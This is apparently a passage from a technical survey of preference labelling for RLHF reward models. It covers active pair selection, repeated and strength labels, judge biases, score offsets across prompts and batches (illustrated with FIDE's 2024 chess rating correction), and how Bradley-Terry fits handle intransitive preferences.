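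Shen and colleagues compared eight selection rules, using two sets of prompts and three language models. D-optimal selection ranked responses most accurately, was best at picking one answer out of 500, and gave results that varied less between runs. It worked better with small batches and frequent retraining. However, another reward model supplied the labels, so the experiments didn't test how well the method works when human judges make mistakes.

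Later work changes the design's objective. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) proposes a criterion with a guarantee on the number of labels needed, which depends on how hard the particular problem is. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, point out that some errors in the weights affect the final policy more than others. They generate a large pool of responses to each prompt and choose all the pairs before labelling begins, giving priority to the errors that would harm the policy most. For DPO, they prove matching upper and lower bounds on the policy's shortfall. In experiments with film reviews and the Anthropic-HH dialogues, their designs used labels more efficiently than common rules of thumb.

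### When random selection is hard to beat

Active selection has done less well in some other tests. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied online DPO, in which the policy keeps generating new responses for judges to compare. The active method chose the prompts on which the policy was least certain what to write, then the pairs with the largest gap in implied reward. It had no consistent advantage over choosing pairs at random, and each round took about 20 times as long.

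Active selection did help a fragile model, Gemma-2B. With one judge, random selection lowered the model's benchmark accuracy by 9.6 points on average, because training collapsed in some runs, while active selection left accuracy unchanged. Oh and colleagues tested only one active method, on models with at most 7 billion parameters, so their result doesn't rule out gains from D-optimal designs.

Human judges may be a bigger obstacle to active selection. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports good results for active selection on simulated control tasks when a program supplied the labels. With labels from crowd workers, none of the active methods beat the same method with randomly chosen pairs. A likely reason is that the workers had different preferences, which a method designed for a single judge can't represent.

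The number of labels available matters too. In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025), a scheme modelled on Swiss chess tournaments worked best when labels were scarce. With almost unlimited labels, a method based on counting wins gave better rankings than random pairs.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) tested selection rules on both reward models and policies. Thirty language models answered each prompt, each rule chose one pair of answers per prompt, and for most rules an AI judge decided which was better. The table shows the gain over the starting model on a reward-model benchmark and the average gain on four benchmarks after DPO.

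| How the pair was chosen | Reward model | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.278 | +0.046 |
| Most uncertain result | +0.297 | +0.016 |
| Two responses likely to be the best | +0.224 | +0.023 |
| Largest plausible gap | +0.339 | +0.120 |
| Best and worst, after judging all 30 | +0.318 | +0.111 |
| Always a large Qwen model over a small one | +0.100 | +0.137 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.02 for reward models and 0.008 for policies as noise. By that standard, choosing the pairs with the most uncertain results was no better than random selection for reward models and worse for policies. Choosing the pairs with the largest plausible gap improved both. This fits the calculation with one feature, in which the best pairs are far from even. Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by rules that favour large gaps were better than policies trained on 60,000 random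 pairs. Reward models needed about 40,000 pairs to match training on the full original dataset.

Compared with random selection, choosing the pair with the largest plausible gap improved the policy's score by 0.20 on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares answers, and by 0.08 on TruthfulQA. The gain was only 0.016 on maths problems, and there was none on instruction following. The method also needs fewer labels but more computation, because thirty models must answer every prompt.

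### One label each, or several?

Suppose there is money for 3,000 labels, and judges pick the better response 70% of the time. If three judges label each pair independently, the majority is right with probability

$$0.7^3+3(0.7^2)(0.3)=78.4\%.$$

The choice is then between 3,000 pairs with 70% of the labels correct and 1,000 pairs with 78.4% correct.

The 3,000 single labels carry more information about the score gap than the majority verdicts do. Each label carries 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 units, so three carry 0.63. A majority verdict carries only 0.41, because it doesn't distinguish a 3–0 vote from a 2–1 vote. Majority voting also raises a 70% win rate to 78.4%, which increases the corresponding score gap from 0.85 to 1.29. A reward model trained on majority labels would exaggerate this gap by half, and the best policy would change as if the KL penalty were a third weaker.

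Keeping all three votes avoids these problems, but new pairs are usually still better, because every pair has its own peculiarities. Suppose the aim is to estimate how often responses with sources beat responses without them. Let $\tau^2$ be the variance of the true win rate between pairs, and $v$ the average variance of a single label within a pair. With $k$ labels on each of $n$ pairs, the estimate has variance $(\tau^2+v/k)/n$. If producing a new pair costs as much as $c$ labels, the best number of labels per pair is

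$$k=\sqrt{c\,v/\tau^2},$$

or one if this is smaller than one. For an average win rate of 70% and a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between pairs, $\tau^2=0.04$ and $v=0.17$. If new pairs cost nothing, each should get one label. If a pair costs as much as five labels, perhaps because an expert has to write the prompt, four or five labels per pair are best.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), on conversational models, tested whether more labels per pair improve reward models. Three people labelled each pair, and the researchers trained two types of reward model on either one randomly chosen label per pair or all three. Accuracy on test pairs with agreed labels was no higher with three labels (70.6% and 72.1%) than with one (71.0% and 72.5%).

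In test sets, however, label errors hid most of the improvement from training. When each test pair had only one random label, the trained reward models scored about 60%, hardly better than untrained ones.

Repeated labels also let developers discard doubtful pairs. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, asked three to five people to label most pairs and kept the three most similar judgments of each. They dropped the 10% of pairs on which these judgments were still far apart, and the 22% whose average preference was close to zero. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, rose from 0.49 to 0.88. Much of that rise is automatic, since the filter removes disagreement. The filter also removes close pairs and questions on which people want different things.

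### What strength labels and ratings add

A plain comparison doesn't record how much better the winner was. The judges in Wang and colleagues' study first rated each response on a five-point scale, then chose the better one and said whether it was slightly better ($m=1$), better ($m=2$) or much better ($m=3$). This let the researchers compare several training methods on the same prompts and responses. In the table, $\Delta$ is the preferred response's score minus the other's, and the results are accuracies on RewardBench.

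| Training method | Loss for one pair | From scratch | Starting from the ratings model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain comparison | $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$ | 91.5% | 92.7% |
| Required margin | $-\log\sigma(\Delta-m)$ | 91.5% | 93.0% |
| Weighted by strength | $-m\log\sigma(\Delta)$ | 92.7% | 93.7% |
| Helpfulness ratings only | Squared error | 93.0% | – |

Using strength as a weight added about one point, which made comparisons roughly as good as ratings. Combining the two worked best. With 2,985 test items, each accuracy has a standard error of about half a point, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

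Ratings and comparisons partly complement each other. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, judges still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Early attempts to turn the ratings into comparisons gave poor results, perhaps because people use a scale differently when they grade responses one at a time.

Weighting judgments by strength makes the scores reflect both how often and how clearly a response wins. Suppose A beats B seven times out of ten and is "much better" each time, while B's three wins are all slight. The weighted loss treats this as 21 wins to 3. The fitted gap rises from 0.85 to 1.95, which implies a win rate of 88% instead of the actual 70%.

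Strength labels had little effect on policies trained directly on the comparisons. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, plain DPO scored 52.8 and the strength-weighted version 52.9.

*ResponseRank* (2025), a more recent paper on learning from preference strength, uses the MultiPref dataset, in which two experts and two crowd workers label each pair and mark each preference as clear or slight. The dataset also records how long each judgment took. About 26% of the labels are ties, which *ResponseRank* excludes. Excluding ties is common, but it discards the kind of pair that Moya and colleagues recommend for teaching a reward model which features to ignore.

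### Where the responses come from

The Qwen rule in Melikidze and colleagues' table needs no judge because it assumes the larger model's answer is always better. It produced the best policy with DPO but did much worse with two alternatives to DPO, so its advantage depends on the training algorithm. It also produced by far the worst reward model. Every pair contrasts the same two models, so a reward model can learn to recognise their styles without learning much about quality in general. By contrast, pairs drawn from thirty models differ in many more ways.

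Editing an answer can isolate a single feature. If someone lengthens an answer and changes nothing else, comparing the two versions gives information only about how much weight judges give to length. Such pairs can separate length from quality when the two usually go together. But they don't show how judges weigh length against accuracy, and a reward model trained on these pairs may learn to recognise traces of the editing.

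Answers from the policy itself are useful to judge because they resemble what the reward model will have to score. As the policy changes, an old dataset covers its answers less well. Wang and colleagues compared DPO on a fixed dataset with methods in which the policy writes new answers for a reward model to score. REINFORCE, one of these methods, reached 85.0 on Arena-Hard, against 52.9 for the best DPO version and 55.7 for the starting model. PPO also generated new answers and used the same reward model but reached only 58.6, so fresh answers can't explain most of the difference between REINFORCE and DPO.

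Duplicate labels can make a dataset look larger than it is. Ten copies of one label affect the fit as much as ten judges who agree, but they contain only one judgment, so the calculated standard errors are too small. If copies end up in both the training and test data, the measured accuracy is also too high.

### Human and AI judges

Another way to use a labeling budget is to assign particular judges to particular pairs, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) discusses in its survey of the statistics. If a judge's skill $\beta$ is known, one label carries $\beta^2p(1-p)$ units of information about the score gap $\Delta$, where $p=\sigma(\beta\Delta)$. For two equally good responses, doubling the judge's skill quadruples the information. But at a gap of 2.4, a judge with $\beta=2$ provides less than half as much information as one with $\beta=1$, because the more skilled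 judge picks the better response 99% of the time and these choices reveal little about the size of the gap. Experts are therefore most useful on close pairs.

This calculation assumes that judges' errors are random, but every judge also has biases. In Wang and colleagues' data, people preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. The order may have influenced them, or stronger models may have written more of the second responses. Wang and colleagues cite much larger order effects for AI judges in 2023. Showing an AI judge each pair in both orders can detect these effects and takes only one extra judgment per pair.

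AI judges can agree closely with one another. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), researchers had three more AI judges label 2,400 answers to legal questions, then rebuilt the preference pairs from the new labels. The preference stayed the same in 91.7% of 1,220 pairs and reversed in 1.2%. The training data therefore depended little on the choice of AI judge, though all the judges could share the same biases.

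A reward model can also learn a particular judge's preferences. Wang and colleagues compared their best reward model, trained on human labels, with another whose training data included GPT-4's judgments. The second model was ahead by at most 2.2 points on test sets with human labels, but by 11 to 19 points on test sets where GPT-4 had decided the correct answers. The two models differed in other ways too, but this pattern suggests that the second had learned to predict GPT-4's judgments in particular.

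A weak judge can do more serious damage to a policy. When Oh and colleagues used DeBERTa, a small, older language model, as the judge, it preferred some policies to the starting model in more than 90% of comparisons, but those policies' accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by more than 10 points. With a stronger reward model as the judge, win rates were only about 50 to 60%, but accuracy fell less.

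More labels help little if nobody checks them. In an experiment for *Skywork-Reward-V2*, adding 12 million unchecked pairs to a small initial set hardly improved the reward model. Performance rose steadily when people verified some of the pairs and an automated process, guided by their work, filtered and corrected the rest. People fully verified fewer than 500,000 pairs, while the automated stage handled tens of millions.

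## Can scores from different prompts, batches or dates be compared?

Developers collect preference labels in batches, often over many months, and retrain their reward models as new labels arrive. They then treat scores from different prompts, judges and dates as comparable. Chess players have treated ratings the same way for decades, and anyone can check the chess scale by comparing the ratings' predictions with the results of new games.

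### How chess ratings drifted

FIDE's chess rating table predicts that a player rated 200 points above an opponent will score 76%. In *Compression and Calculation Improvements* (2024), the statistician Jeff Sonas told FIDE that such players had scored only 68% over five years of games. Against opponents rated 1400, players rated near 1000 performed as if rated 1144, and players rated near 2000 performed as if rated 1731, a difference of 587 points instead of the expected 1,000. Sonas concluded that real differences in strength in this range were only about 60% as large as the ratings implied.

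He blames the way new players enter the system. Since 2015 the most common first ratings have been between 1000 and 1199, and on average these players gained points in their very first rated games. That was too soon for much improvement, so their first ratings must have been too low. Much of what they gain comes from their opponents. Ghita, in *Why chess ratings don't mean what they used to*, gives the example of an adult rated 1900 who draws with a junior rated 1500 but already playing at the 1900 level. The adult's expected score under Elo is 92%, so with $K=20$ the adult loses 8.4 points by drawing. The adult is now slightly underrated and will take points from later opponents. Two juniors who have improved can't correct their low ratings by playing each other, because with equal $K$ one gains exactly what the other loses.

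Between 2010 and 2013, some newcomers' initial ratings were too low and others' were too high, and the errors roughly cancelled out. Later, underrated newcomers far outnumbered overrated ones. This lowered the ratings of the weakest established players first and the strongest last, since top players mostly play each other. Ratings therefore fell more at the bottom of the scale than at the top, which widened the gaps between players.

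Random error in the ratings probably contributes too. When two players are listed 200 points apart, luck has usually widened the gap a little, so the favourite scores less than expected even if ratings are right on average. An influx of fast-improving juniors makes ratings less accurate, which would strengthen this effect.

### The correction of March 2024

On 1 March 2024 FIDE gave every player rated below 2000 a one-time bonus:

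$$\text{new rating}=\text{old rating}+0.4\,(2000-\text{old rating}).$$

A rating of 1000 became 1400, and 1500 became 1700. Two players who had been 200 points apart were now 120 apart. At that gap, FIDE's table predicts that the higher-rated player will score 66%, close to the 68% that Sonas had observed. *FIDE Adjusts Ratings For 350,000 Players In Major Change*, by TarjeiJS, reports that about 350,000 players received the bonus and nearly 70,000 with higher ratings did not.

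FIDE also tried to stop the gaps from widening again. It raised the minimum rating from 1000 to 1400, and it now adds two imaginary draws against 1800-rated opponents to the results that set a player's first rating. These draws pull extreme first ratings towards the middle, as the regularisation penalty does in a Bradley-Terry fit. FIDE restored an older rule that counts any gap above 400 points as 400. When Sonas replayed the games of 2022 and 2023 with compressed ratings, about two-thirds of the favourites' shortfall disappeared.

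Otto Milvang, a Norwegian arbiter on FIDE's Technical Commission, objected that the change would undo past deflation but not prevent more of it, because talented juniors would still climb at the expense of established players. He also argued that a minimum rating makes the ratings just above it unreliable, and that national pools rarely mix. The mean rating was 1803 in Germany and 1298 in India, and nobody could say how much of that difference was real, which applying one formula to both countries doesn't resolve.

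The early results partly support him. *FIDE rating changes*, by the blogger vladchess, reports that newcomers in the first seven months started at 1571 on average. The previous year's newcomers had started at 1331, which the formula converts to 1599, so the imaginary draws had not moved newcomers further from the minimum. *FIDE Ratings Revisited*, also by vladchess, shows that by June 2025 the average rating was falling by about one point a month and players had clustered at 1400. The falling average is weak evidence of drift, though, because about 3,500 new players join each month, and if they are weaker than the rest, the average falls even when every rating is correct.

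Games between players from different countries provide better evidence. Ghita (vladchess) found that more than 80% of rated games in 2025 were between players from the same federation. From nearly 200,000 international games, he estimated that Vietnamese players performed 101 points above their ratings, and Swiss and Austrian players 64 points below. Errors of this size would make an 1800-rated player in Hanoi a clear favourite over an 1800-rated player in Vienna, though players who travel abroad may not be typical of their countries.

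### Did the ratings change, or did the players?

If every player improves by the same amount, their ratings should stay the same. Ben-Moshe and Genesove (2026), in *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes*, think something close to this happened after September 2020, when a much stronger version of the free chess program Stockfish was released. They studied 3.9 million games. The median rating was 1951 before the Covid interruption and 1928 after it, but the share of draws rose from 24% to 28%. Draws are more common between stronger players, so the rise suggests that players improved. The increase was about as large when the same two players met again with the same colours.

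For each current rating, they then looked for the earlier rating at which players had got the same results. A simple formula, $560+0.79R$ for a current rating $R$, accounted for more than 90% of the change in wins, draws and losses.

| Current rating | Points needed to match pre-Covid results | Points FIDE added in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1700 | 206 | 120 |
| 1800 | 186 | 80 |
| 1900 | 165 | 40 |
| 2000 | 144 | 0 |
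| 2200 | 102 | 0 |

The two columns concern different questions. FIDE wanted rating gaps between current players to predict their results, and it could add another 100 points to everyone without changing those predictions. Making a rating mean the same in 2019 and 2023 requires evidence from outside the rating system. Ben-Moshe and Genesove used draws, but this evidence is indirect because they had no data on the moves and players may also have become more cautious.

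Computer analysis of players' moves measures their strength more directly. *Recent scientific research on chess skill and its development* (Howard, 2026) reports that such studies suggest a 2700 player today is as strong as a 2700 player in 1971. If so, the number of players rated above 2700 grew from two in the early 1970s to 35 in July 2026 because players improved, not because ratings inflated.

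### Every prompt has its own zero

Most preference data contain no comparisons between responses to different prompts, whereas chess has at least some games between countries. Adding any constant $c(x)$ to all the scores for a prompt $x$ therefore doesn't affect the fit.

This offset has no effect on the policy that RLHF aims for, but a change of scale does. Replace the reward $r(x,y)$ with $a\,r(x,y)+c(x)$, where $a>0$. The best policy becomes

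$$\begin{aligned}\pi'(y|x)&=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{a\,r(x,y)/\beta}\,e^{c(x)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'|x)\,e^{a\,r(x,y')/\beta}\,e^{c(x)/\beta}}\\[4pt]&=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/(\beta/a)}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'|x)\,e^{r(x,y')/(\beta/a)}}.\end{aligned}$$

The factor $e^{c(x)/\beta}$ is the same for every response, so it cancels. The factor $a$ remains, which is equivalent to dividing $\beta$ by $a$. For example, doubling all the scores has the same effect as halving $\beta$.

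Some methods don't use a common zero. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a judge compares every pair of responses the policy wrote for a prompt, and a response's reward is its average margin over the others. If the two responses in each pair get margins of equal size and opposite sign, the rewards for every prompt add up to zero. These rewards can still train the policy, but their average stays at zero however much the policy improves.

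### Where the offset does harm

Suppose two answers to a cooking question score 3 and 2, and two answers to a legal question score 1.5 and 0.5. A developer who keeps every answer scoring above 1.75 keeps both cooking answers and neither legal answer. But the legal scores would fit the comparisons equally well with 2 added to each, and both legal answers would then pass, with scores of 3.5 and 2.5.

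The same problem affects any rule that applies one threshold to all prompts, such as passing a question to a stronger model when the answer scores too low. For such uses, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends also converting scores into calibrated probabilities. But if the conversion depends only on the score, it keeps the responses in the same order, and the cooking answers still rank higher.

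Average scores can be safely compared when two policies answer the same prompts, because each prompt's offset appears in both averages and cancels in the difference. If the policies answer different prompts, or the mix of prompts changes during training, part of the difference may be due to the offsets.

*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) examined the size of the problem in practice by testing six reward models on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses from 0 to 4 for helpfulness. Each model scored four responses to each of 378 prompts, and the researchers kept the 30% of all responses that the model scored highest. These had an average rating of 3.20 to 3.33, depending on the model, compared with 2.83 for choosing at random and 3.73 for choosing by the ratings themselves.

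So the scores contain useful information about differences between prompts, even in models trained only on same-prompt pairs. This is probably because a reward model learns from those pairs which qualities make a response better, such as accuracy, and then detects more of them in the answers to some prompts than to others. The model can't learn from same-prompt pairs how much to add or subtract for the prompt itself, because both responses share the prompt.

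Differences between prompts can distort reward scores. On HelpSteer2, a later dataset, they accounted for 34 to 64% of the variation in the six models' scores but almost none of the variation in human ratings. Most reward models also gave lower scores to responses to longer prompts, although people rated those responses about equally helpful. Filtering a training set by a score threshold would therefore remove too many of the longer prompts.

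Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also calculated where the selections fell short of the best possible one. Keeping each model's order within prompts but choosing the ideal number of responses from each prompt would have raised the average rating by 0.36 to 0.48. Correcting the order as well would have added only about 0.04 to 0.06. These figures overstate the possible gain because each response was rated only once, and the ideal selection favors responses whose ratings were high by chance. Even so, the order within prompts, which is all that standard benchmarks measure, accounted for the smaller part of the shortfall.

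### Comparing responses to different prompts

One way to fix the offsets is to ask judges to compare answers across prompts. Sun and colleagues point out that the Bradley-Terry model allows this, and they argue that it also gives cleaner labels. Responses to different prompts usually differ more in quality than responses to the same prompt, which makes the better one easier to spot.

Suppose the scores of responses to one prompt have a standard deviation of 1, and a judge has skill $\beta=1$. The gap between two responses to that prompt then has a standard deviation of 1.41, and the judge labels 72.5% of pairs correctly. If the average score also varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 1, the gap between responses to different prompts has a standard deviation of 2, and the judge labels 77.8% of pairs correctly. Sun and colleagues prove that cross-prompt labels are at least as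 accurate on average as same-prompt labels whenever judges' accuracy rises with the gap at a decreasing rate and each prompt's scores have the same symmetric, single-peaked shape, though their centre and spread may differ.

They then trained reward models on 40,000 labels of each kind, using six language models and two datasets, and had each reward model pick the best of 500 answers. The reward models trained on cross-prompt labels picked better answers than those trained on same-prompt labels. The advantage was largest when the same-prompt pairs were close in quality. It shrank when each same-prompt pair consisted of the best and worst of ten responses, though even then cross-prompt labels did no clear harm.

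This is good evidence that cross-prompt labels can improve the ranking within a prompt, but it doesn't show that the resulting scores are comparable between prompts. Picking the best of 500 answers to one question doesn't depend on the offset, the constant added to the scores of all answers to that question. The labels also came from another reward model, whose own offsets affected which of two answers to different questions was labeled better. If its developers trained it on same-prompt pairs, those offsets were arbitrary, and the labels reflected them.

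The simulated judge was also equally skilled at within-prompt and cross-prompt comparisons, which people may not be. In the example, cross-prompt labels lose their advantage if the judge's skill on those pairs falls from 1 to 0.71. It also isn't clear what criterion the judge should use. A competent answer to an easy question may satisfy its reader completely, while a brilliant answer to a hard one leaves the problem half solved. The first is better if the criterion is how satisfied each reader will be, but the second is better if it is how close each answer comes to the best anyone could write. The two criteria give different offsets, so the instructions would have to specify one.

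Differences between prompts accounted for 26% of the variation in HelpSteer's human ratings and almost none in HelpSteer2's. The two projects used different raters, procedures and responses, any of which may explain the gap, but Modrzejewski and Radzikowski couldn't separate their effects.

### When the reward model or the judges change

Retraining a reward model on the same comparisons can change every offset, since the data don't determine them, and can also change the order of responses. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski retrained models with the same settings, 15 to 19% of same-prompt pairs changed order. A threshold chosen for one version may therefore select quite different responses with the next.

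A threshold may not even carry over to new data with the same model. Thresholds that kept 30% of the responses in one half of HelpSteer kept 26 to 35% in the other half. On HelpSteer2, they kept 46 to 60% for five of the six models. Some of that increase may reflect better responses, because different language models wrote the HelpSteer2 responses.

New judges or clearer guidelines change the scale too. More consistent judges widen the score gaps, just as majority voting does. If training the judges raises the share of judgments that favour the better of two answers from 70% to 80%, their score gap grows from 0.85 to 1.39, although neither answer has changed.

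Public leaderboards go through similar changes, which can move scores even when no model has improved or got worse. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that on 12 May 2026 the site began to count votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into contests between two models. These chats contained longer and harder prompts and more programming, and Arena warned that scores might shift slightly. In July it recalculated one model's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards. In October it redefined a measure of how well AI agents use the command line, and many models' scores changed.

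### Putting scores back on one scale

The simplest remedy is an *anchor*, an item whose score stays fixed. Stored responses make good anchors because they never change, unlike chess players, who improve and age. One anchor is enough to correct an overall offset, but correcting the scale takes at least two. More are better because they also show whether a conversion exists. Suppose three stored responses scored 0, 1 and 2 under the old reward model and score 0.5, 2 and 3.5 under the new one. Multiplying the old scores by 1.5 and adding 0.5 converts them to the new scale. If the new scores are instead 0.5, 3.5 and 2, the two models rank different responses highest, and no change of zero or scale can convert one set of scores to the other.

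However, anchors for one prompt don't fix the offset for another. A set of stored responses to 100 prompts can show that a new reward model scores 0.4 higher on average, but not whether legal answers should score lower than recipes.

Batches can also share some items. If $h$ shared items each have a standard error of $s$ in each batch, and the errors are independent, the estimated shift between the batches has a standard error of $s\sqrt{2/h}$. With $s=0.2$, that is 0.28 for one shared item and 0.09 for ten. This error affects every score comparison between the batches, as in the barbell graph.

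Overlap also helps detect a change in the judges, if we know how consistent judges normally are. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68% of the time. So about 70% agreement between new judges and old labels doesn't by itself show that their standards differ.

A joint refit fits all the data, old and new, together. It works well for a leaderboard whose models stay the same, and it can include terms for known differences between batches. When Arena added votes from ordinary chats, it found that they favoured the model shown on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation, so it added a term for each bias to the Bradley-Terry fit. Such terms can remove a constant advantage, but they can't correct for a change in what voters value. Refitting also changes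 old scores, so a score quoted last year may no longer match the current list. For its redefined measure of command-line use, Arena promised to publish past scores under the new definition, which would let readers compare dates on the same basis.

Ghita uses a similar joint refit to produce estimates for chess countries. The refit gives more weight to even games and includes chains of results through several countries. It predicted the results of games held back for testing better than a method that used only each country's direct results.

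A common way to remove offsets between prompts is to subtract the average score of some reference responses to the same prompt. A centred score of 1 then means one point better than the reference model's average on that prompt. This helps a developer see where a policy has improved, but it can be harmful when selecting data. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted the average of twelve reference responses per prompt, and the average rating of the selected HelpSteer responses fell for all six reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33. On a set of instructions that a program can check, the share of selected responses that followed them fell by 6 to 11 percentage points. Subtracting the average removes real differences between prompts along with arbitrary ones, and an answer can score well merely because the reference model did badly. Dividing by the spread of each prompt's scores, as some group-normalised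 rewards do, also changes the scale, which amounts to using a different $\beta$ for every prompt.

Ratings did better, because they contain the information that same-prompt comparisons lack. If $e_j$ is the difference between the reward and the human rating of response $j$, the average squared error over the $n$ responses to a prompt splits into two parts:

$$\frac1n\sum_j e_j^2=\frac1n\sum_j(e_j-\bar e)^2+\bar e^{\,2}.$$

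The first part depends only on differences within the prompt, and the second compares the average reward with the average rating. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained otherwise identical models with both parts, with the first part alone, and with the average ratings shuffled between prompts. In the larger of two model sizes, using both parts raised the average rating of responses selected across prompts by 0.12 compared with the first part alone, and by 0.11 compared with shuffled averages. The model trained with the first part alone was slightly better at ordering responses within a prompt (76.1% against 75.3%). When they trained on HelpSteer2 instead, the model with both parts beat a Bradley-Terry model by 0.18.

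Nobody has yet shown that this kind of selection produces better language models. In a preliminary test, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained one policy on preference data filtered by raw scores and another on data filtered by centred scores. The two filters selected very different data, but AI judges had no clear preference between the policies, and neither policy clearly beat the model it started from.

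## What does a single score do with cycles and other misfits?

Bradley-Terry scores can fail to match people's preferences in two ways. The more serious one is *intransitivity*, a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A, so no ranking agrees with all three results.

In the milder failure, the order is consistent but the log-odds aren't additive. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 70% of the time. The ranking A, B, C puts the usual winner first in every pair, but under the Bradley-Terry model the first two win rates imply that A beats C 84% of the time. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) defines win probabilities as stochastically transitive if the usual winners fit into a single order, which is true in this example but not in a cycle.

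Both failures are forms of *misspecification*, the condition in which no scores can reproduce the true comparison probabilities.

### How the choice of pairs settles a cycle

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. If judges compare every pair equally often, the fitted scores are all equal. If they instead compare A with B 1,000 times and each of the other pairs 100 times, A wins 730 comparisons, B wins 370 and C wins 100. The fit then puts A 0.71 above B, with C midway between them.

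| Result | True rate | Fitted rate, equal sampling | Fitted rate, mostly A against B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 70% | 50% | 67% |
| B beats C | 70% | 50% | 41% |
| C beats A | 70% | 50% | 41% |

The second fit closely matches judges' preferences on the pair they compared most, but reverses the other two. If judges had instead compared B with C 1,000 times, B would have come first and C last. The number of times each pair is compared therefore determines which answer comes first, even though the judges' preferences are the same. The effect on training can be large. With $\beta=0.1$ and a reference policy that gives the three answers equal chances, the best policy under the second set of scores produces A 97% of the time, although judges prefer C to A.

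Pukdee and colleagues prove a general version of this. If $i$ truly beats $j$ with probability $p$ and the scores predict $q$, the expected loss on one comparison is

$$-p\log q-(1-p)\log(1-q)=H(p)+\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q).$$

The first term, the entropy $H(p)$, is the loss that a perfect prediction would still incur, and the scores don't affect it. The second is the extra loss from predicting $q$ instead of $p$. If a share $w_{ij}$ of the comparisons are between $i$ and $j$, the average loss is

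$$\text{constant}+\sum_{i<j}w_{ij}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{ij}\,\|\,\sigma(s_i-s_j)\big).$$

Fitting scores therefore finds the Bradley-Terry model nearest to the true preferences, with each pair weighted by how often judges compared it. Mathematicians call this a *projection*. In the example, equal scores have an extra loss of 0.082 per comparison on every pair. The second fit cuts this to 0.002 for A and B but raises it to 0.17 for the other two pairs. Over the 1,200 comparisons, the total extra loss falls from 99 to 36.

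If some set of scores reproduces the true probabilities exactly, the weights on the pairs stop mattering once there is enough data, because the same scores are best for every pair. So if reweighting the pairs changes the fitted scores by more than chance would, the preferences don't fit on one scale.

Pukdee and colleagues also simulated two sets of preferences with the same projection, one that followed the Bradley-Terry model and one that didn't. As the data grew from 128 to 131,072 comparisons, the fitted scores approached the same target in both cases, even though the predicted win rates stayed wrong when the preferences didn't follow the model. The average error in those rates fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points when the model was correct, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 points when it wasn't.

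### Drawing chosen and rejected responses independently

One way of building a dataset guarantees that a single score per response will fit. Suppose that for each prompt, one process draws the chosen response and another process independently draws the rejected one. Let $p_+(y)$ and $p_-(y)$ be their probabilities of producing the response $y$. The odds that $y$ is the chosen response in a pair with $y'$ are then

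$$\frac{p_+(y)\,p_-(y')}{p_+(y')\,p_-(y)}=\frac{p_+(y)/p_-(y)}{p_+(y')/p_-(y')}.$$

This is a ratio of two strengths, as the Bradley-Terry model requires, and the score of $y$ is $\log\big(p_+(y)/p_-(y)\big)$.

Developers can meet the condition by having a strong model write every chosen response and a weak model write every rejected one. But the resulting score measures how much more likely the strong model is than the weak one to write a response, not the response's quality. If 60% of the strong model's responses and 20% of the weak model's contain a list, and the responses don't otherwise differ, a list adds 1.79 points whether or not readers like lists. This may be why pairs that always compared a large Qwen model with a small one produced such a poor reward model in the selection experiments.

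Ordinary labelling breaks the condition that the chosen and rejected responses be independent, because when a judge picks the better of two random responses, a mediocre one usually wins only if its rival is bad. The Bradley-Terry model can still fit such data perfectly. Pukdee and colleagues prove only that if the model fits, some other dataset with independent draws has the same win rates. They suggest using statistical tests of independence to detect misspecification, but such tests could raise a false alarm on ordinary preference data.

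Their warning about edited responses is more useful. If someone writes each chosen response by editing the rejected one, the two depend strongly on each other. For example, if editors shorten long answers, add warmth to curt ones and add substance to chatty ones, then short answers beat long ones, friendly answers beat short ones, and long answers beat friendly ones. The data then contain a cycle even if no reader has circular preferences.

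Most preference datasets don't show this cycle among individual responses. When each response appears in only one comparison, the comparison graph has no loops, and scores can match any set of results if the gaps between them can be infinite. The conflict appears only when a reward model computes scores from shared features such as length and tone. The scores then can't match every result, and the mix of edits in the data determines which style scores highest.

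### How much of the data can a ranking express?

When the comparison graph has loops, one can measure how much of the data a single set of scores fails to explain. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) does this with Hodge theory, a tool from geometry and physics. *Hodge Laplacians on graphs* (2015) calls the method HodgeRank and describes a variant that ranked 17,770 films from 100 million Netflix ratings.

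Let $Y_{ij}$ be the observed log-odds that $i$ beats $j$, and $m_{ij}$ the number of comparisons between them. HodgeRank chooses the scores that minimise

$$\sum_{i<j}m_{ij}\,\big(Y_{ij}-(s_i-s_j)\big)^2 .$$

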